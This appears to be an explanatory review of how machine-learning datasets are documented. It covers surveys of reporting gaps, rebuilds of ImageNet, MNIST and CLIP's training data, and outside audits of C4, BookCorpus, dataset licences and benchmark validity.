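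In 2025, three students supervised by Liem and Demetriou wrote bachelor's theses that applied a similar method to large conferences. Each student took the 25 most cited papers from the past two, five and fifteen years and listed the datasets they used. The students ranked the datasets by the combined citations of the papers using them and examined the top 20 for each period. All three used the same 27-question form, which extended the list Geiger and colleagues had used. Geiger and colleagues had skipped the questions about annotation for the many papers that reuse existing labels. The students covered these papers too, because they went back to the original description of each dataset.

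In *Behind the Labels*, Scorția (2025) found no information for 29.6% of the applicable questions about CVPR datasets. The total number of annotators was missing for 67% of datasets, and the reason for choosing them for 62%. Completeness varied widely even among well-known image datasets, with COCO lacking 18.5% of the information, ImageNet 35.7% and Pascal VOC 2007 46.4%.

In a thesis on NeurIPS, Lupșa (2025) found that 89% of datasets came with a description of the kinds of items collected, but 48% had no information about annotator training and 43% had none about how far the annotators agreed. Missing information about training didn't always mean that the annotators were unprepared. Of 28 dataset papers that didn't mention training, 20 stated that the annotators had received written guidelines.

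In a thesis, Košutić (2025) examined 49 datasets behind papers at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. The source of the labels was clear for 54.5% of the datasets to which the question applied. Dataset authors explained their choice of annotation scheme for only 26.7% of datasets and their sample size for only 17.0%. However, Košutić counts both "no" and "no information" as negative answers, so some of the low figures for annotation combine steps that people skipped with steps that they didn't report.

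These are student projects completed in a matter of weeks. Usually only one student read each dataset's description, and Scorția did not calculate agreement between readers before the full coding. The theses also aren't independent, because the students shared a spreadsheet and evaluated a dataset only once if several of them needed it. Scorția writes in one place that 10 of 45 datasets reported a measure of agreement between annotators, and in another that 59% did. Scorția seems to have counted some datasets more than once in the percentages, because the thesis refers to both 45 datasets and 60.

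The gap between two of the theses is more worrying. Using the same form, Lupșa found a rationale for the choice of items in 87% of datasets, and Košutić in 42.9%. They examined different datasets, which may explain part of the gap, but they probably also had different ideas of what counts as a rationale. One reader might accept "We chose Wikipedia because it is large and free", and another might not.

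The original claim is about methods papers that introduce a dataset along the way, and none of these samples consists of such papers. Geiger and colleagues read application papers, the studies of the NeurIPS track covered dataset papers, and the Delft students mostly read descriptions of well-known datasets. Such methods papers are also hard to find by searching. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers 1,603 papers from ACL and related language conferences, but it found its candidates through phrases such as "manual annotation" in titles and abstracts, and doesn't claim to represent everything at those conferences. If a group labelled a few thousand sentences to test a new model and mentioned this only in an appendix, the search would probably miss their paper.

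The closest thing to a count comes from a side study in Lupșa's thesis, which looked at 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers published since 2020. About 35% used datasets that were not public. The papers had introduced most of these datasets to train or test a model, not as their main contribution. When the files are private, outsiders have little beyond the paper's description. The thesis doesn't separately report how complete the descriptions of private datasets were. It found only that 55% of the 49 papers discussed the annotation of their data, or its absence, in some degree of detail.

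### What authors leave out most often

The figures below, from the four studies with the most similar questions about labelling, show the share of papers or datasets with no information.

| Detail | Geiger and colleagues, Twitter papers | Geiger and colleagues, three groups of disciplines | Scorția, CVPR datasets | Lupșa, NeurIPS datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of annotators | 85% | 84% | 39% | 48% |
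| Number of annotators | 45% | 64% | 67% | – |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 46% | 69% | – | – |
| Instructions to annotators | 47% | 49% | – | – |
| Who the annotators were | 24% | 42% | – | – |
| How far annotators agreed | 30% | 50% | 41% | 43% |

(In the first two columns, the last row covers only papers with overlapping annotators, of which there were 37 and 6.)

Application papers leave out annotator training most often, but it may be the least important omission. Geiger and colleagues counted only live practice with feedback as training, and they weren't much concerned about the result for the Twitter papers, since many labelling tasks don't need it. It matters more when authors don't state whether several people labelled each item. Agreement between annotators can't be measured unless they label some of the same items, and a reader who isn't told can't tell whether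 a label came from one person or five.

Reasons are probably missing even more often than procedures. In the AAAI thesis, 91.8% of datasets came with a description of the kinds of items they contained, but fewer than half came with a reason for choosing them. Bhardwaj and colleagues, citing earlier research, explain that people who plan a dataset tend to record their conclusions but not the rationale.

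The table also reflects what the researchers chose to ask. Geiger and colleagues were interested in human labelling, and the Delft students built on their questions. As the studies describe them, neither form has an entry for how the builders filtered the data, removed duplicates or split it into training and test sets. Bhardwaj and colleagues do score data processing, but as a single element. Annotation is the part of building a dataset that people have counted most carefully, so the table doesn't show that it is the worst documented.

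Much of the text that trains language models has no human labels, and its contents depend on filters and deduplication. A paper on such a dataset could leave out every threshold used in those steps and still lose no marks on questions about annotators, because those questions would not apply.

### Whether reporting is improving

The evidence for improvement is patchy. The best comes from Giner-Miguelez and colleagues, who tracked two data journals over several years. The share of articles that profiled the annotators rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2023, and the share that discussed the limits of the data rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.4% in 2022. Authors were no more likely than before to report their annotation tools or how they had checked the labels.

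Dataset documentation at machine-learning conferences may be improving too. *Datasets Aren't Enough* (2025), which combines ratings by people and by AI models, examined dataset papers from conferences held from 2022 to 2024. At several of these conferences, a growing share of papers included annotation guidelines and some form of quality assurance. CVPR had the lowest share throughout and improved only slightly in 2024. The study links this to CVPR's lack of strict policies on dataset documentation.

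The NeurIPS dataset track shows no such progress over its first three years, even though its requirements became stricter. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the median dataset met the minimum standard on 78% of elements in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. They claim only that they found no improvement, and with ten datasets a year the drop could easily be chance. Structured documentation also fell, from 80% to 50%, but that is a difference of about three datasets. Wu and colleagues used a much larger sample and found datasheets in 48%, 62% and 53% of papers over the same years, which is no clear trend.

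The Delft theses found better documentation in more recent periods, but this may not mean that new datasets are described more carefully. Košutić found positive answers to 24.1% of the questions about annotators for the fifteen-year period, 35.0% for the five-year period and 43.3% for the two-year period. In Scorția's thesis the share of missing information fell from 33.7% to 26.2%. These periods refer to when the citing papers appeared, and those papers may use much older datasets. ImageNet, which dates from 2009, is near the top of Scorția's list for the most recent two years. Much of the apparent progress at CVPR could have come from researchers switching from Pascal VOC to the better-documented COCO.

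Lupșa noticed that the datasets in the most recent NeurIPS papers seemed to have far fewer gaps in their descriptions, but largely because many of the questions about labelling no longer applied. Some datasets had no labels, and others had labels generated by a machine or taken from an outside source. In the remaining cases, papers still reported little about annotator training or agreement, although they had become better at stating the number of annotators.

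Model-generated data will probably become a bigger obstacle to measuring progress. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* found that the share of papers with such data rose steadily at every conference it covered. A researcher who counts omissions with a list of questions about human annotators will mark most of the questions "not applicable" for a model-generated dataset, and may record an improvement even if the authors never named the model.

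## Rebuilding a dataset from its description

Researchers can test whether missing details matter, which a count of them doesn't show, by rebuilding the dataset from its published description and seeing whether the scores change.

### Two senses of reproducibility

To reproduce a result, a researcher can download the same files, run the same code and check that the score matches, even if nobody knows where the files came from.

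The researcher can also collect new data by the same procedure and check whether the result still holds. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, call this "dataset replication" and compare it to repeating experiments in the natural sciences. It tests whether a classifier that recognises the photographs in a benchmark can also recognise other photographs of the same kind. The researcher needs to know how the builders made the dataset to determine which photographs are of the same kind.

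### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They chose these two partly because their creators had documented them carefully, which should have made the job easier than for most datasets.

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The original builders typed each class's synonyms into image search engines and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pick out the pictures that matched. Recht and colleagues imitated the validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which most papers report their scores. Almost all of these came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched there for the same synonyms. They started with photographs from the year after the 2012 release of ImageNet, since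 the original builders might have used up the good ones from earlier. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order may depend on a model trained on ImageNet, which would have favoured pictures that such models already recognise.

The searches produced 208,145 candidates. Workers saw them in grids of 48, with a definition of a class, and selected the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The team had hidden some original ImageNet pictures in the grids, and these had an average selection frequency of 71%.

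The next step was to decide how many votes a picture needed. ImageNet's builders had used a different threshold for each class, but their papers don't give the thresholds. Jia Deng, one of the builders, outlined the algorithm for calculating them in his PhD thesis but left out details such as how many pictures it used. Recht and colleagues doubted that the old thresholds would have helped much, because the 2018 workers were different people from those from 2010 to 2012 and might judge pictures differently.

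They therefore built three test sets from the same candidates, each with 10,000 pictures, ten per class. For the "matched" set, they sorted each class's hidden ImageNet pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew new pictures in the same proportions. They used simpler rules for the other two sets.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original |
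|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

On the matched set, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The 14-point gap between the matched set and the easiest one is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy. Yet all three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers had approved, so "annotators verified the images" would accurately describe any of them.

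Unlike in the invented example of a missing vote threshold, the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. Accuracy on the matched set followed a simple formula:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A classifier that gets 80% on the original pictures therefore gets about 68.6% on the new ones, and one that gets 70% drops to about 57.5%. The missing thresholds make little difference when choosing between classifiers, but they matter when estimating how often a classifier makes mistakes.

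Recht and colleagues considered several causes for the drop. With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for about one point of it. Researchers might also have tuned their classifiers to the original pictures over years of reuse. If so, each improvement on the original set should have brought a smaller one on the new set, but it brought a slightly larger one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder, because of small differences in how the workers had judged them.

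Better documentation might not have prevented the drop in accuracy. The record of CIFAR-10 was good enough for the team to match the search keywords behind each class, and two of the researchers took the role of the students who had labelled the original. Accuracy on the new test set still fell by 3 to 15 points.

The team's own checking also affected the results, raising one standard network's accuracy by about 4 points. They did 33 rounds of removing unsuitable ImageNet pictures and choosing replacements. In one round they noticed that about half of the "great white sharks" were statues or museum models, which were rarer in the original. A paper could easily reduce all this to "we reviewed the images manually", but then nobody could repeat it.

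### How much of the drop came from the rebuilding

Engstrom and colleagues argued that most of the drop on the matched set was an artifact of the matching. They illustrate this with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The records of these coins are identical to those of the rigged coins, but about half of the fair coins kept will land tails on the next flip.

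A selection frequency based on ten workers also depends partly on luck. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, whereas the new candidates came straight from a search and included many poor ones. A new candidate approved by eight of ten workers was more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a mediocre picture that had scored well by luck. Matching by score therefore filled the new set with pictures that were slightly worse than their scores indicated.

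Engstrom and colleagues made a simple model of this. Let *s* be the share of all possible workers who would approve a picture, and suppose that *s* follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β among the new candidates, and one with parameters α + 1 and β in ImageNet. (A beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.) If *n* workers judge each picture, the rebuilt set has the distribution

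$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{candidates}}(s)$$

With α = β = 2, for example, ten workers per picture produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With forty workers, the set is 91% like ImageNet, and the match becomes perfect only with infinitely many workers.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this on the real pictures by collecting new judgments from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's pictures and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, which had been two points ahead in the earlier experiment. Both figures may have risen because the team paid more and hired only workers with good records. Those changes are unlikely to explain the reversal, because the workers couldn't tell which set a picture came from. The team also found supporting evidence in the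 original votes. When they repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated what the drop would have been if the two sets had truly matched. Using the 40 new votes without further correction reduced it from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for small samples brought it to 4.6, and a full statistical model of the voting to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. In all three estimates, imperfect matching accounts for at least half of the drop. Some of the remaining drop may have a similar cause, because two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original pictures, while only one group had approved the new ones.

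The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' findings. After it, classifiers that are better on the old pictures no longer clearly gain more on the new ones. They don't gain less either, although one would expect them to if researchers had tuned them to the old set.

The missing thresholds partly caused the error, because the team used matching to replace them. If the team had been able to apply the original filter to the new candidates, with similar workers, chance would have affected both sets in the same way. But similar workers may not have been available, so publishing the thresholds would have helped without fully solving the problem.

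### MNIST's missing steps

Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the MNIST digits from the original scans, so they needed no new pictures or workers. Because the scans were the same, any mismatch had to come from how the digits were selected and processed. They could also check every guess against the released files.

Bottou had co-written the two paragraphs that describe MNIST, and he and Yadav knew of unusual code for shrinking images in Lush, an old programming system. The code calculates exactly how much each old pixel overlaps each new one. Most software uses a quicker approximation, and nobody could have guessed the exact method from the two paragraphs.

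Yadav and Bottou's first reconstruction of MNIST behaved like the original in experiments, but they couldn't reliably match its digits to the originals. So they looked for easy cases, such as the lightest zero in each training set, and adjusted the shrinking and centring until the grey pixels at the edges agreed. An algorithm could then pair nearly all the digits. They inspected the worst pairs, worked out what had gone wrong, and repeated the process. By the fifth version, no pixel in a typical digit differed by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and only 147 of the 60,000 training digits were shifted by a whole pixel. They still could not explain why the originals had so many pixels with a value of exactly 128.

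The work also exposed mistakes and gaps in the description of which digits the builders had used. The two paragraphs give the size of NIST's test collection as 58,527 digits, but it had 58,646. Later papers add that 5,000 of the released test digits came from each of NIST's two collections, but don't identify them. Yadav and Bottou found that 5,001 of the test digits seem to be a random selection from the high-school students' writing. The other 4,999 are consecutive digits from only 48 Census Bureau employees.

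The reconstruction recovered close copies of the 50,000 lost test digits, which no researcher had used to tune a classifier. The table gives the error rates of six types of classifier trained on the original MNIST.

| Classifier | Official test digits | Rebuilt copies of the same digits | Rebuilt copies of the lost digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 2.94% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.47% | 1.80% |
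| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 0.81% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.42% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.53% |

The choice of test digits mattered more than the small remaining errors in image processing. Classifiers made between 8% and 43% more errors on the lost digits than on the official ones.

Yadav and Bottou attribute this pattern to 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 digits. That is plausible, but every classifier in the table was tested on the same official digits, so the pattern would look the same if those digits happened to be slightly easy. Either way, the ranking is nearly unchanged. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, but the differences between them are only a few hundredths of a point, too small to be meaningful.

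Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings of classifiers are more reliable than their error rates. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another 170, and they share most of their mistakes. The comparison then depends only on the digits where they differ, so the general difficulty of the test set cancels out. By their calculation, the conclusion that the second classifier is better would still hold after more than 4,500 such comparisons on the same digits. But after just 50 experiments, the uncertainty about the first classifier's true error rate would be half a percentage point either way, more than the 0.3-point gap between the two.

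### CLIP and its 400 million captions

OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. It can then sort photographs into named categories without seeing labelled examples of those categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) present CLIP mainly as a training method. They built a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs to train it but never released the dataset. Surveys of documentation have mostly missed methods papers like this one that also introduce a dataset.

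"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how its dataset was built in one paragraph and a footnote. OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. To this OpenAI added two-word phrases with "high pointwise mutual information" (words that occur together much more often than chance would predict), the titles of Wikipedia articles "above a certain search volume", and any WordNet entries not already on the list. The paper doesn't give the thresholds for mutual information or search volume, and it describes the source of the pairs only as a variety of public places on the internet.

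The missing information concerns CLIP's training data, which seems to matter a great deal. CLIP attracted attention because its accuracy holds up unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations and found that this robustness comes almost entirely from the training data.

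Without OpenAI's data, other researchers struggled to separate the effects of CLIP's method from those of its dataset. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) trained a copy of CLIP on a public dataset, LAION-400M, and got lower accuracy than OpenAI had, but could only suggest that the data might be the reason. As *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out, LAION imitates OpenAI's dataset but uses the finished CLIP model to filter the image-text pairs. LAION could therefore be built without knowing OpenAI's procedure, but it inherits whatever biases the model has.

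Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to infer the procedure. They rebuilt the list of queries first:

| Part of the list | Entries | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet entries | 86,654 | All of them, as in CLIP |
| Single words from Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences, as in CLIP |
| Two-word phrases | 100,646 | Mutual information of at least 30, estimated |
| Wikipedia titles | 61,235 | At least 70 page views, estimated |

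"Demystifying CLIP Data" estimates the cutoffs missing from the CLIP paper by working backwards from the total of 500,000 search queries. The researchers allowed about 100,000 queries for two-word phrases, found the cutoff that would produce that many, and gave the remaining places to Wikipedia article titles. They couldn't find Wikipedia's search volumes, so they used page views from 26 random days.

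They substituted Common Crawl for the unnamed source and found 1.6 billion pairs whose text matched at least one entry. Only 16,000 of the 500,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches each, but these accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The word "photo" alone had 54 million.

The limit of 20,000 pairs per query corrects this imbalance. OpenAI's paper doesn't explain how to choose 20,000 pairs when a query has more, so Xu and colleagues drew them at random. In their version, the probability of keeping a pair is

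$$1 - \prod_{e}\left(1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{t}{c_e}\right)\right)$$

where *e* runs over the entries that the text matches, *c*ₑ is the number of matches for that entry in the whole pool, and *t* is the limit. A text that matches only "photo" has about one chance in 2,700. If it also contains a term with fewer than 20,000 matches, it is certain to stay.

To test the procedure, they trained the same model in the same way on each version of the data and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs with different random seeds.

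| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl | 54.1% |
| English text only | 57.4% |
| Text that matches the list | 60.8% |
| Matching text, with the limit per entry | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's own dataset | 63.4% |

The limit added nearly five points. Without it, even using all 1.6 billion matching pairs, four times as many as the limited version had, gave only 61.9%. Limits of 15,000 and 20,000 both gave 65.5%, and 35,000 gave 65.4%, so the exact number hardly mattered within that range. People rebuilding the dataset would have lost little if OpenAI had omitted only the number and they had guessed one in that range, but they could have lost several points if OpenAI hadn't mentioned a limit at all.

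The source of the data may matter too. Xu and colleagues also applied their procedure to DataComp, a public pool also drawn from Common Crawl. A billion pairs from DataComp gave 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for the same number from their own collection. They suspect an unintended filter in DataComp, which gathered only images whose web addresses begin with "http" and so missed sites that use shortened internal addresses. But the two sets also used different limits per entry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

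Xu and colleagues' training set gave a higher average score than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean they recovered OpenAI's procedure. A faithful copy should have given about the same accuracy as the original on every task. Instead, their model was 11 points better at identifying types of car and nearly 10 points better with bird species, but almost 11 points worse on FER-2013, a test of facial expressions, possibly because they blurred faces before training. Many of their web pages must also be newer than CLIP, since the crawls ran from January 2021 to January 2023. Several procedures still fit the paragraph and the footnote, and only OpenAI knows which one it used.

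### Filters in language-model data

Researchers who build text datasets for language models usually test one decision at a time by training a model on each version. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares 23 recipes for training data, including C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. All three come from Common Crawl, but their builders filtered it and removed duplicates differently. A paper that described its data only as "filtered Common Crawl" could be referring to any of them.

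The results vary by processing step. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed the filter that uses a model to judge quality and kept only its fixed rules. Models trained on the result scored about the same, but the full set of filters had retained twice as much good text. Scores fell throughout training, however, when the researchers removed only exact copies and left in texts with nearly the same meaning. They attribute the drop to pages that follow a common template.

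A step can also matter more for one kind of text than another. *FineWeb2* trained models on 350 billion tokens from before and after deduplication, separately for each of several languages. Removing duplicates generally helped, but the benefit varied greatly between languages and had no clear relation to how much text exists in each. A test in English therefore can't show whether omitting this step from a paper's description would matter for Swahili or Thai.

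Model size can even reverse the result. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares filtered datasets with the unfiltered pool of web text behind them, measuring loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss, 3.37. Filtered data was better for models that were small or trained briefly. An unreported filter threshold could therefore matter to a university group with a few processors but not to a company that trains much larger models, or the filter could help one and harm the other.

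Researchers need many training runs to tell whether a difference between data recipes is larger than chance would produce and whether it lasts as models grow. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 recipes in 14 configurations, with three random seeds for each, and released all the models and data so that other groups can make these checks.

### Which decisions mattered

Decisions about which items to include, such as ImageNet's voting rule, CLIP's limit per query and the choice of MNIST's test digits, had the largest effects. Image processing mattered less, apart from the half-pixel error in centring the MNIST digits. How precisely the builders reported a decision had little to do with its importance. OpenAI published CLIP's exact limit per query, where a rough figure would have been enough, but not the source of the image-text pairs, which may have been more useful to know.

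Gaps in the description of test data and training data have different consequences. A test set that is harder or easier than expected affects every classifier's score, so their ranking mostly stays the same. Better training data raises only the score of the team that has it. If the paper doesn't describe that data well enough for others to rebuild it, readers may credit the new method instead.

These examples are too unusual to show how often missing details change results. People rebuild famous datasets, which may be better documented than average, and attempts that fail completely probably don't get published. On the other hand, a dataset like CLIP's attracts researchers because the missing details seem important, so the examples may also exaggerate the typical effect.

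The people who did the rebuilding also had unusual advantages. Yadav and Bottou could ask MNIST's creators what they remembered, and Recht and colleagues corresponded with Alex Berg, one of the researchers behind ImageNet. Both teams could compare their work with the released files. Someone rebuilding an obscure private dataset from a paragraph in a methods paper would have no files to compare against and might not get a reply from the authors.

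## Auditing a dataset from outside

Most people who examine somebody else's dataset want to know whether they can trust it. In a dataset audit, people who did not build the dataset examine it against a stated standard, such as a law, a licence or the dataset's own description.

When a paper leaves out details about its dataset, a plausible guess isn't much use to an auditor, who has to establish what the builders actually did. Someone rebuilding ImageNet, by contrast, can try several voting thresholds and see which gives the best match.

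### What auditors want to know

Auditors usually ask who and what is in the data, whether the builders obtained it lawfully and fairly, and, mainly for benchmarks, whether it measures what it is named for. They can answer part of each question from the files but need the builders' records for the rest.

| Question | What the files can show | What the builders have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Who and what is in the data? | Topics, languages, duplicates, copies of other people's test questions | Where they looked, what they filtered out and by what rule |
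| Did they obtain it lawfully and fairly? | Copyright notices, email addresses and other personal details | Sources, dates of collection, licences, consent, annotators' pay |
| Does it measure what its name says? | The test items and their official answers | What ability they meant to test, how they chose the items, what they told annotators |

The date of collection is easy to overlook, but it matters because terms change. A book can be free to download one year and on sale the next.

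### C4 and the pages its filters removed

The builders of C4 ran a single snapshot of Common Crawl, from April 2019, through a series of filters. One filter deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The builders published their scripts but not the resulting text, and running the scripts costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released the data in three versions and studied what C4 contains and what the word list removed.

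| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages in the snapshot | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

They learned a lot just from inspecting the finished dataset. Google's patent site had supplied more text than any other website. Over a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these are probably machine translations. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States, and there were only 3.4% as many on servers in India. (A server's location is a rough guide to where the writer lives, since many sites use data centres abroad.)

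The team also searched C4 for test questions from well-known benchmarks. In five test sets for writing tasks such as summarisation, between 1.9% and 24.9% of the reference answers appeared in C4 word for word. A model trained on C4 could have memorised those answers, so its scores on those tests may be too high.

Dodge and colleagues studied the word list by comparing the versions with and without it. The list had removed about 30 million pages. Based on the totals in the table, the removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. This difference makes sense because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

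A computer sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% should not all be counted as mistakes, because some may have been hateful or obscene pages that the builders also wanted to remove.

The team then used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The word list had removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain because the model was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, and it may have treated some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. The gap is wide enough, though, that at least part of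 it is probably real.

An auditor with only the finished files might have noticed that C4 contains very little African American English (0.07% of pages, by the same model's estimate), but couldn't have told whether a filter had removed it or Common Crawl had never contained much. Dodge and colleagues could tell because C4's builders had published the word list and scripts, and because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots.

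### A datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of novels and other books from the self-publishing website Smashwords. Researchers built it for a methods paper, to train a system that matches scenes in films with passages in books. The paper describes the dataset in one short paragraph and a table of six statistics. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models.

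Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, tried to write the missing datasheet for BookCorpus years after its release. The dataset's builders had stopped distributing the files, but Bandy and Vincent found a security hole in the builders' website, used it to get a copy, and reported it. They couldn't be sure that this was the version used to train BERT, though its word count matched the published one exactly. For comparison, they collected details of 411,826 books listed on Smashwords in 2021.

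The paper reports 11,038 books, but the files contained only 7,185 different ones, and some appeared as many as five times. The copies were mostly in folders for different genres, so the builders had probably downloaded one genre at a time and never removed the repeats. The paper also gives a minimum length of 20,000 words, yet 655 files were shorter, apparently because they had lost part of their text, and another 98 were empty.

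Bandy and Vincent also found many copyright notices. One, which appears 111 times, says that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes". They matched 2,680 of the books to their 2021 listing, and 406 of these were no longer free.

Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus but only 16.0% of the 2021 Smashwords listing. This comparison is less reliable because the catalogue had grown a lot since 2014 and BookCorpus contains only long, free books. Smashwords also hides adult erotica unless the visitor asks to see it, which could have affected the comparison. The BookCorpus paper doesn't mention whether the builders changed this setting. Bandy and Vincent didn't change it and seem to have missed over 150,000 books as a result.

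A datasheet's questions about people and procedures were much harder to answer. Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to questions about who had collected the books, over what period, and whether anyone had kept the uncleaned text. They could see that someone had removed the opening and closing matter from some files, but not what rule had been used. They could only answer "Likely no" to questions about whether there had been an ethical review and whether anyone had told the books' authors.

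### Licences and lost sources

People often start with a dataset's licence when checking whether they may lawfully use it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. People use these collections to finetune language models, which means training them further, for example to follow instructions.

For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence they could find in its paper and on the sites that host it. They kept only those that the dataset's own authors had given to the data, not to the accompanying code. They then sorted the datasets by permitted use, applying the strictest licence when a dataset had several.

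GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where researchers look for datasets, listed no licence for between 69% and 72% of them. After the audit traced the licences, only 31% of the datasets had none. Many of the missing licences therefore existed but were not listed on these sites.

Mahari and colleagues also report that the terms on the three sites were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of datasets respectively. These figures include restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence, so the share listed with a licence that was too permissive was smaller. On Hugging Face, for example, the annotators found 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use. The site listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often copied the code's licence by mistake.

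The sources of the text were harder to recover. Researchers take datasets from one another, reformat them and pack them into larger collections, and after a few rounds the original source is often lost. Volunteers read about 500 papers to reconstruct the list of sources. Even then, they could trace 7% of the datasets only to undisclosed web pages.

Finding the right licence doesn't prove that using the data is lawful, because builders can't grant rights that belong to someone else. The annotators recorded only what builders had claimed. BookCorpus's builders, for instance, stated no restrictions, although many of the books in it carried their own. The audit also treats OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence, a classification some people dispute.

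In 2023, 12% of the new datasets came without a licence, down from between 50% and 80% in earlier years.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

An audit can show that a benchmark's scores mean little even if it finds nothing wrong with the text or its licence. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to use tasks as proxies.

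In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They filtered 46,114 papers by keyword and with a language model, then divided the remaining papers among 29 expert reviewers. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered the same questions about what it was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

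Of the benchmark papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

Test items were often poorly chosen as well. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is little evidence of how the model would handle large ones. Someone reading the questions might not notice this, but would know to look for it if the benchmark's paper explained where the questions came from and why they were chosen.

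The review covers only what authors reported, so a benchmark without stated evidence of validity may still be a good one. Most papers had a single main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.52, which is only moderate agreement. This suggests that judgments such as whether a definition is "contested" depend a good deal on the reviewer.

Whether GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a valid test depends on what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its creators also describe it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and say the problems demand reading comprehension as well as logic. Nobody can tell from a low score which of these skills a model lacks. Separate tests of reading and arithmetic would help, as would labels showing how much of each skill a problem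 needs.

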